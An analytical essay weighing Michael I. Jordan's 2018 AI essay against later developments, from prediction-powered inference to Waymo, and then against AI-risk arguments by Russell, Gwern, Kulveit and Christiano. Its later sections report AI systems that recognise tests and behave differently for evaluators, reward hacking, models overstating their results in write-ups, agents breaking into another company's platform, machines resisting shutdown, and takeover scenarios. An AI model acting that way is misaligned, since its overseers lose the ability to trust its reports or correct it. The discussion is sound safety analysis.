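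If the regulator limits the value of a licence to $200 million, a useless drug earns $10 million on average, which only covers the trial, while a good drug still earns $160 million. Each dollar the company stakes on a useless drug has a 5% chance of returning $20 and otherwise returns nothing, for an average of $1. Statisticians call a quantity an e-value if its average is at most 1 when there is no real effect. Jordan and his colleagues proved that a contract of this type removes the profit from useless products if and only if its payoffs are e-values. The regulator could also leave the prize at $1 billion and demand a trial that only 1% of useless drugs would pass. Either way, the contract improves the mix of submissions only if companies have some idea which of their drugs are useless.

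He applies similar reasoning to personal data. In his "three-layer data market", a platform such as a payment service learns from its users' purchases and sells what it learns to other companies. Users who dislike this may leave, so the platform can promise to add random noise to the data. More noise attracts users but lowers the price buyers will pay. Jordan and his colleagues calculate where this market settles, and a regulator could use the result to compare privacy rules by their total benefit to everyone involved. In the interview he calls the market a toy model.

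The most developed commercial example is United Masters, a company that connects musicians with listeners and with brands that need songs. Jordan sits on its board and advised on the design of its market. He says it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and calls it a case of collectivist AI that has created jobs. That figure doesn't show how many of the musicians make a living from it.

Jordan also thinks uncertainty is different when many people face it at once. Suppose 90 ducks know that one side of a lake usually has 60 portions of grain and the other side 30. A duck that considers only its own odds goes to the richer side every time. If they all do this, 90 ducks share 60 portions and leave 30 uneaten. If each duck instead picks the richer side two-thirds of the time, about 60 go there and 30 go to the other side, and each gets roughly one portion. Real animals often split up like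 this. A language model that gives millions of people the same good tip recreates the ducks' problem, as did the navigation app in Jordan's airport example.

### Correcting a model's predictions

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which Jordan wrote with four colleagues at Berkeley, introduced a method that lets researchers use an unreliable model safely without understanding how the model works. The method is a good example of the engineering Jordan has in mind.

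Suppose a hospital group wants to know what share of its reported heart spots are genuine. It has 10,000 scans with a reported spot and a program that estimates, for each scan, the probability that the spot is real. A panel of experts has time to check only 100 more scans, which the group picks at random from the same clinics. The method combines the two sources:

estimate = average prediction on the 10,000 scans + average of (truth − prediction) on the 100 checked scans

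If the program's predictions average 0.60, and on the checked scans they run 0.05 too high, the estimate is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the estimate, is

√(variance of the errors / 100 + variance of the predictions / 10,000)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, the first term gives 0.025 and the second adds almost nothing. The panel's yes-or-no verdicts have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 100 checked scans alone would give a standard error of 0.050. The panel would have to check nearly 400 scans to do as well without the program.

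| Illustrative figures | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 0.60 | at most 0.005 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Checked scans alone | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Both together | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The predictions alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it misses the true share if that share is 0.55. Jordan described a real case to Machine Learning Street Talk. His team used AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, to ask whether proteins with a certain kind of fluctuation are more likely to undergo phosphorylation, a chemical change that can switch a protein on. Laboratories had measured too few such proteins to settle the question. AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures produced a very narrow interval far from the true value, probably because its training data contained few proteins of this kind. Adding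 a small number of laboratory measurements shifted the interval so that it included the true value. Jordan expects the problem to keep coming up because scientists usually ask about things that nobody has studied much.

The method corrects an average, not individual predictions, so it would not tell a couple whether the spot on their own scan was real. It also needs enough checked cases of the right kind. With a risk of 1 in 200, a sample of 100 fetuses would contain half a case of Down syndrome on average, too few to measure how often affected fetuses have spots. If the program's errors vary more than the true values do, this simple version gives a less precise estimate than the checked cases alone.

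The basic version of prediction-powered inference also assumes that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same population. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some situations where the populations differ, but a clinic with a new scanner would normally need to check cases from that scanner, and someone would have to notice that the old checks no longer applied. The method can therefore correct an outdated figure like the one Jordan's geneticist quoted, but its users need a record of the data's provenance to know when a correction is due.

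Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for an average comes from survey statistics. This suits Jordan's argument, since an established statistical technique corrected one of the most admired systems in AI. Other statisticians have extended the method. *FAB-PPI* adds prior knowledge about the quality of the predictions. *Generalized prediction-powered inference, with application to binary classifier evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) uses a broader version to evaluate programs that sort cases into two groups.

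Jordan makes a similar complaint about language models, which he says give answers without error bars. He thinks that when a user asks a model how sure it is, the model mimics what people on the internet have said in reply to similar questions. A patient who learns that the survival figures for an operation are ten years old will trust them less, and Jordan wants systems to make that adjustment numerically. One of the researchers behind a study of how people and chatbots express uncertainty, writing in Fortune (2026), reported that the two often attach different percentages to words such as "maybe" and "probably".

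But a model can use "probably" unusually and still be right about the odds. Jordan also goes too far when he says that predicting the next word involves no thinking about uncertainty. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and its training penalises misplaced confidence. These are probabilities of words, not facts, so a model may split its probability between "car" and "automobile" without any uncertainty about what happened. Researchers can also measure how well a model estimates its chance of being wrong, by checking whether the answers it rates at 80% are right 80% of the time. Jordan cites a 2025 finding that models were systematically overconfident, but models have changed a great deal since then.

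### Abstract reasoning in mathematics and medicine

The 2018 essay's forecast that has held up worst is that computers would not, for the foreseeable future, match people at reasoning abstractly about real situations. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer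 check each step, according to GeekRadar (2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

These results refute the forecast for abstract reasoning. In May 2026 Jordan still expected AI to make mathematicians faster without putting them out of business. He may be right that they will stay in business, but a model that solves open problems from a single prompt does much more than speed people up.

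Jordan could answer that he wrote about real situations, such as those in medicine and transport, rather than about proving theorems. His worries about engineering also matter least in mathematics, because a correct proof holds everywhere and doesn't go out of date, unlike a risk figure from an old scanner.

Medicine is a closer test of Jordan's forecast. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) described a study in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and they scored 47%. Choosing the next test with incomplete information is abstract reasoning about a real kind of situation, so the results count against the forecast even as Jordan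 worded it.

It doesn't solve the provenance problem. In a simulated case, the system can work from the findings it receives, and it scores well if it interprets them correctly. Jordan's geneticist also interpreted her findings according to the published study. A high diagnostic score doesn't show that a system would detect when a study no longer applies.

Even so, better reasoning weakens one of Jordan's main arguments for new infrastructure, that there are too few statisticians to check every case. A cheap program with the skills of a good statistician could check cases in every clinic. It would still need to know which scanner made the image and which one the study had used, so someone would have to keep the records Jordan asked for. But human-like reasoning and medical infrastructure would then be parts of the same solution, which the essay gives little reason to expect.

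### Cars without a control tower

Jordan said that a car that drives as well as a person would not be enough, and that a good transport system would look more like air-traffic control. He told Hanson that he disliked the word "autonomy" because planes that each decided for themselves where to go would probably cause chaos.

Waymo's driverless taxis now provide more than half a million rides a week without central control of traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported the company's figures for more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may be a poor guide to the current cars' safety.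 The figures still count against Jordan on safety, because better individual drivers seem to have brought a large benefit before anyone built a traffic system around them.

In November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Jordan might have expected this kind of problem. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had already done so once that year, after similar incidents in May. Waymo said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

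A shared system that told every car about closures might have prevented the first incident. But the regulators want Waymo to show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which means improving how each car drives. The ban is therefore weak evidence for Jordan's prediction of a transport system like air traffic control.

Waymo's crash figures also don't test Jordan's claim about congestion, the problem he cared about most in his airport example. Safer cars take up just as much road, and the figures don't show whether journeys have become quicker.

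Jordan now describes a hybrid of a lot of automation and some human involvement, and compares it to pilots taking over from an autopilot when needed. Waymo's service already has some of this, since remote staff help when a car gets into difficulty. Reimer calls the service "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

### The Turing test and the artificial chemist

In 2019 Jordan predicted that people who sold AI would soon trumpet a solution to the Turing test. The best-known announcement came instead from two university researchers, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

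Jordan correctly predicted that someone would announce a pass, but was wrong about who would do so. The gap between the two figures supports his complaint that the test "incentivizes fakery", since the model passed because of an adopted persona. But he was too dismissive of the method, because more data and computing did produce a machine that could pass. In May 2026 he conceded that AI had in some ways solved the old problem, if it is defined as narrowly as in the Turing test.

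Jordan's argument about the artificial chemist is harder to judge. He wrote in 2018 that nobody should put off building chemical factories until a machine could design them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested a similar idea within AI research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, the kind of misplaced confidence Jordan complains about. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method.

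This supports his advice for the autumn of 2026, because an engineer who needed a new training method could not simply have left the job to a machine. It is much weaker evidence of how long that will remain true. In mathematics, AI has already found methods that people had missed. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) described a way to multiply very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, where decades of work had reached only about n^2.37. A computer can check a proof that such a method works, but researchers have to run a new training method to find out how good it is. A chemical factory also needs a trial run, which no proof can replace.

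## How people who warn of advanced AI answer the argument

At least one researcher who worries about advanced AI, Shah (2018), answered Jordan by name in the month the essay appeared. In *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, he agreed that the media exaggerated both human-like machines and their dangers, and that people would soon build useful systems without giving them human intelligence. But he asked why an AI with human intelligence couldn't build self-driving cars by doing whatever human engineers would do. He thought one possible answer was that nobody knew how to give it all the data people have, and he wished Jordan had discussed this. He suspected that they really disagreed about how close such machines were, or about when to start thinking about the risks.

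The better-known replies to Jordan's argument, from Stuart Russell, Gwern Branwen and the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", were aimed at other people whose views resemble his. Jordan has not answered most of these replies directly, though his other work suggests what he might say.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley like Jordan, discusses when to start work on making AI safe in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*. He imagines that astronomers find an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody knows how long a defence would take to build. If human-level AI were 30 years away and making it safe took 25, the work would have to begin within five years. So even if Jordan had been right in 2018 that such machines were very far off, that alone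 would not have been a reason to put off thinking about them.

### Competence and the wrong objective

Russell thinks the danger comes from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People can't list everything they care about, so a machine may sacrifice whatever they left out, and a more capable machine can do more damage this way. For example, a city might tell a traffic system to minimise the average journey time. If there are 99 trips of 20 minutes and one 80-minute ambulance transfer in a day, the average is 20.6 minutes. Cancelling the transfer lowers the average to 20, which meets the objective better even though the patient never reaches hospital.

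Russell's argument doesn't require the machine to resemble a person. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* recalls that some early AI research tried to emulate human thinking, but that the field settled on a different standard, under which a machine is intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Jordan's doubts about whether anyone understands human thought therefore don't affect the argument. A machine also wouldn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

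Russell criticized Rodney Brooks, among others, who also wrote a commentary on Jordan's essay. Brooks thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that the program might understand them and still have no reason to avoid them, if its objective gave them no weight.

As a remedy, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. This uncertainty could make a machine accept human control. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 70% chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 30% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average. If the machine asks first, and the user always allows the good action and stops the harmful one, the average rises to 7. A machine that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by asking. The benefit also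 depends on the user's judgement. If the user decides correctly less than 70% of the time, the machine does better on average by acting without asking.

Jordan comes close to this view without mentioning it. He told Machine Learning Street Talk in May 2026 that he did not want to be "the God figure at the top" who designs a human value function, and that a system should let people express their preferences as they arise. When the interviewer said that Hinton and Russell described a technology that improves itself and acts as an agent, Jordan called this science fiction and did not address the problem of wrong objectives.

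Jordan would probably answer that a market has no single objective that someone could get wrong. But each program in the market has its own objective, such as its owner's profit, and a very capable program might pursue it by deceiving customers or evading the rules. The same problem arises in the teams of people and machines that he favours, since a team works badly if one member pursues something the others don't want.

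### Aids that turn into agents

Many of the aids Jordan admires, such as search engines, give people information and leave the decision to them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition will undermine this arrangement. Gwern calls a program that only supplies answers a tool AI and one that acts by itself an agent AI. The essay answers people who hope to stay safe by building only tools. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, took as his model Google Maps, which suggests a route that the user is free to ignore.

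Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose a program takes five minutes to analyse a scan and a doctor takes five minutes to check the result. Making the program 100 times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to just over 5, because the doctor still takes five minutes. Removing the doctor then cuts it to 3 seconds. The better the program gets, the more a hospital gains by dropping the check, and a hospital that keeps it may lose business to one that doesn't.

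Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can learn when acting doesn't help and answer questions instead, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. The distinction between the two is also less clear than it seems. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had learned only to predict text, yet Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies are now trying to build agents because their customers want them.

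Jordan credits autopilots, with pilots ready to step in, for making airline crashes rare. Gwern points out that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, so it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer. We can't tell from accident records alone. Suppose autopilots alone would have 50 accidents, and pilots prevent 45 of these but cause 10 others. Human error would then account for 10 of the 15 accidents that happen, yet removing the pilots would more than triple the number of accidents.

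Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is closer to Jordan's view. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, which Drexler thinks could together do what people expect from a single superintelligent agent. Such a collection would be a kind of infrastructure, although Drexler takes very advanced AI much more seriously than Jordan does. He doesn't regard services as a complete answer to the danger. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

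Jordan would probably reply to Gwern that the rules of a market determine which systems succeed, and that people can change the rules. Suppose dropping the doctor's check saves a hospital $50 per scan but causes one extra serious error per 10,000 scans, and each such error does $1 million of harm. The expected extra harm is $100 per scan. Keeping the check saves the hospital money only if it has to pay for that harm. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to continue.

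Liability works well for ordinary failures of autonomous systems, such as misread medical scans, but it works badly where a competitor can move to a country with looser rules, and it fails completely if an accident leaves nobody alive to collect damages. Jordan's approach is therefore weakest against the failures Russell fears most.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence for good even without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As machines become cheaper or better than people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step towards this loss of influence can look sensible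 to whoever takes it.

This could happen through the kind of market Jordan admires. Such a market supplies what buyers will pay for, and most people's money comes from their work. If machines did most of that work, a household able to pay 20 cents for a unit of electricity would lose it to an automated factory that could pay 30. The market would still be doing what Jordan says markets do well, collecting scattered information and directing goods to the highest bidders, but fewer of those bidders would be people.

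It would be a mistake to treat this as a refutation of Jordan's essay.

Jordan also judges whole systems rather than single machines, and he told Machine Learning Street Talk that he worries more about "labor and capital relationships" than about AI deciding to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends that worry by arguing that one way people could lose control is through a shift of income from workers to the owners of machines. But the paper's argument counts against his hope that well-designed markets will create enough work, since a musician or a driver can only earn a living from a market if machines don't offer the same thing for much less.

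*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weak point, because mass unemployment or political unrest might interrupt the progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* holds that people can still prevent the outcome, but only with international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new fundamental research. Jordan's work on incentives could be part of that research.

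### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Others shared Jordan's fear of a distraction. *Big bang, low bar* answers an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

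One group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

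The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Effect on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

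Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted their results for the number of tests, because about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none of the hypotheses were true. Only the rise of 0.18 stayed clearly significant, and it counts against the distraction claim. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the claim, narrowly missed the adjusted threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

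This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It has little bearing on Jordan's complaint, which was about what researchers build. A survey respondent can rate two dangers as serious, but a doctoral student who spends five years on one problem can't spend them on another. In 2026 Jordan was especially worried about people in their twenties, who he said were hearing that AI would either wipe out humanity or leave them nothing to do. Testing his concern would mean tracking which subjects students chose, or how grants and jobs were divided, as warnings about AI became more common.

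### The warnings of 2026 and Jordan's replies

The dispute became much sharper in September 2026, when a young researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might cause human extinction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, also backed the warning. He had long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

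Christiano went further in three lectures in Toronto in November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. A reward hack is a way for a model to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted, which is a current form of Russell's wrong objective.

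Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Patel reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, if nobody slows down. If both figures cover roughly the same period, and only such a system could take over, they imply about a 30% chance that it would do so once it existed. These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against.

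Jordan's two interviews came before these lectures, so neither replies to them. In October he told the French newspaper Libération that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term" rather than an absurd one (published in English as Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He doesn't mind people discussing it, but he thinks the discussion does great harm when it dominates public debate.

Jordan then summarised Hinton as arguing that we have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. On this account, we can therefore copy it as often as we like and combine what the copies learn, which results in exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan said that none of these steps was credible.

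Jordan has good grounds to question whether neural networks show how the brain works, but a machine could become superintelligent without working like a brain. There is less reason to doubt that AI programs can be copied easily and that what the copies learn can be combined. The same program can run on thousands of computers, and developers routinely train many copies of a network on different examples and then average the changes.

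The last step is much less certain. For random errors, a thousand times as much data of the same kind makes an estimate only about 32 times more precise. Whether growth is exponential depends on how much a better system speeds up its own improvement. If doubling its ability doubles the speed of progress, growth is exponential. If doubling its ability makes progress only about 41% faster, ability eventually grows with the square of time, increasing about a hundredfold when the time increases tenfold. Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that he didn't see self-improvement "getting out of control", but he didn't estimate how much better systems would speed up progress. He also said of the idea of fusing many artificial brains, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." That is hard to defend, since how much thought the idea deserves depends largely on whether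 it is true.

Jordan called Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, "a little different" because he does work that focuses directly on safety. Bengio has warned of the same kind of catastrophe as Hinton, and of machines that deceive people and try to preserve themselves. Goldman (2026) reported in January that Bengio's research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". Jordan therefore distinguishes Bengio from Hinton by what each does about the danger, but doesn't answer Bengio's reasons for fearing it.

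Much of the October interview is about motives. Jordan said that young employees who resign in protest are naive and want to appear virtuous, and that they keep their stock options. He said that AI companies talk about saving humanity to attract attention and to have an excuse when they miss their financial targets. He called their requests for regulation "theater", because they also want to control how governments regulate them. Some of this may be true, and it is a reason to look closely at rules companies write for themselves. But these motives don't affect whether a machine with the wrong objective would be dangerous. Jordan's own work on drug approval shows how a regulator can get good results from companies that care mainly about money.

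### Bad engineering and dangerous machines

Libération also asked Jordan about an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform. He mainly blamed bad engineering, saying OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do anything and encouraged them. Chemical engineers, he said, would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He mocked people who saw the incident as a sign that the agents were self-aware and wanted to destroy humanity.

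If OpenAI did encourage the behaviour, the incident is weak evidence that agents develop hostile aims by themselves. But Russell's argument does not depend on AI being self-aware or hostile, and he himself calls the standard model "simply bad engineering". The two explanations conflict only if existing good practice could control much more capable systems.

Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that "AI safety" was a buzzword, and that engineers can use a system they don't understand if its behaviour is predictable and they build the right things around it. For example, a bank that refuses a loan could show the applicant 50 similar people and say which of them got loans. The interviewer objected that behaviour alone can mislead, just as a farmer's behaviour misleads a hen that never expects to have its neck broken, and the conversation then turned to protein structures.

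Christiano gave a reason to take the hen example seriously. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, 500 tests have a 99% chance of exposing the problem. If it recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 5%.

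This is a harder form of Jordan's provenance problem. The geneticist applied figures from one scanner to images from another, and a company that trusts such tests likewise relies on results from conditions that no longer hold. A record of the scanner's model would have revealed the geneticist's mistake, but no similar record would reveal the company's, because the system itself makes the tests unrepresentative. Chemical engineering has no ready-made method for this, because chemicals don't behave differently when they are being tested.

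Jordan's comparison also supports a pause, which he dismisses as theatre when companies propose it. A chemical company that couldn't contain its explosions would have to stop until it could. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. One of his reasons is that a company whose system had been stolen could no longer slow down if it saw its models going wrong. He thinks no current method, on its own, has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.
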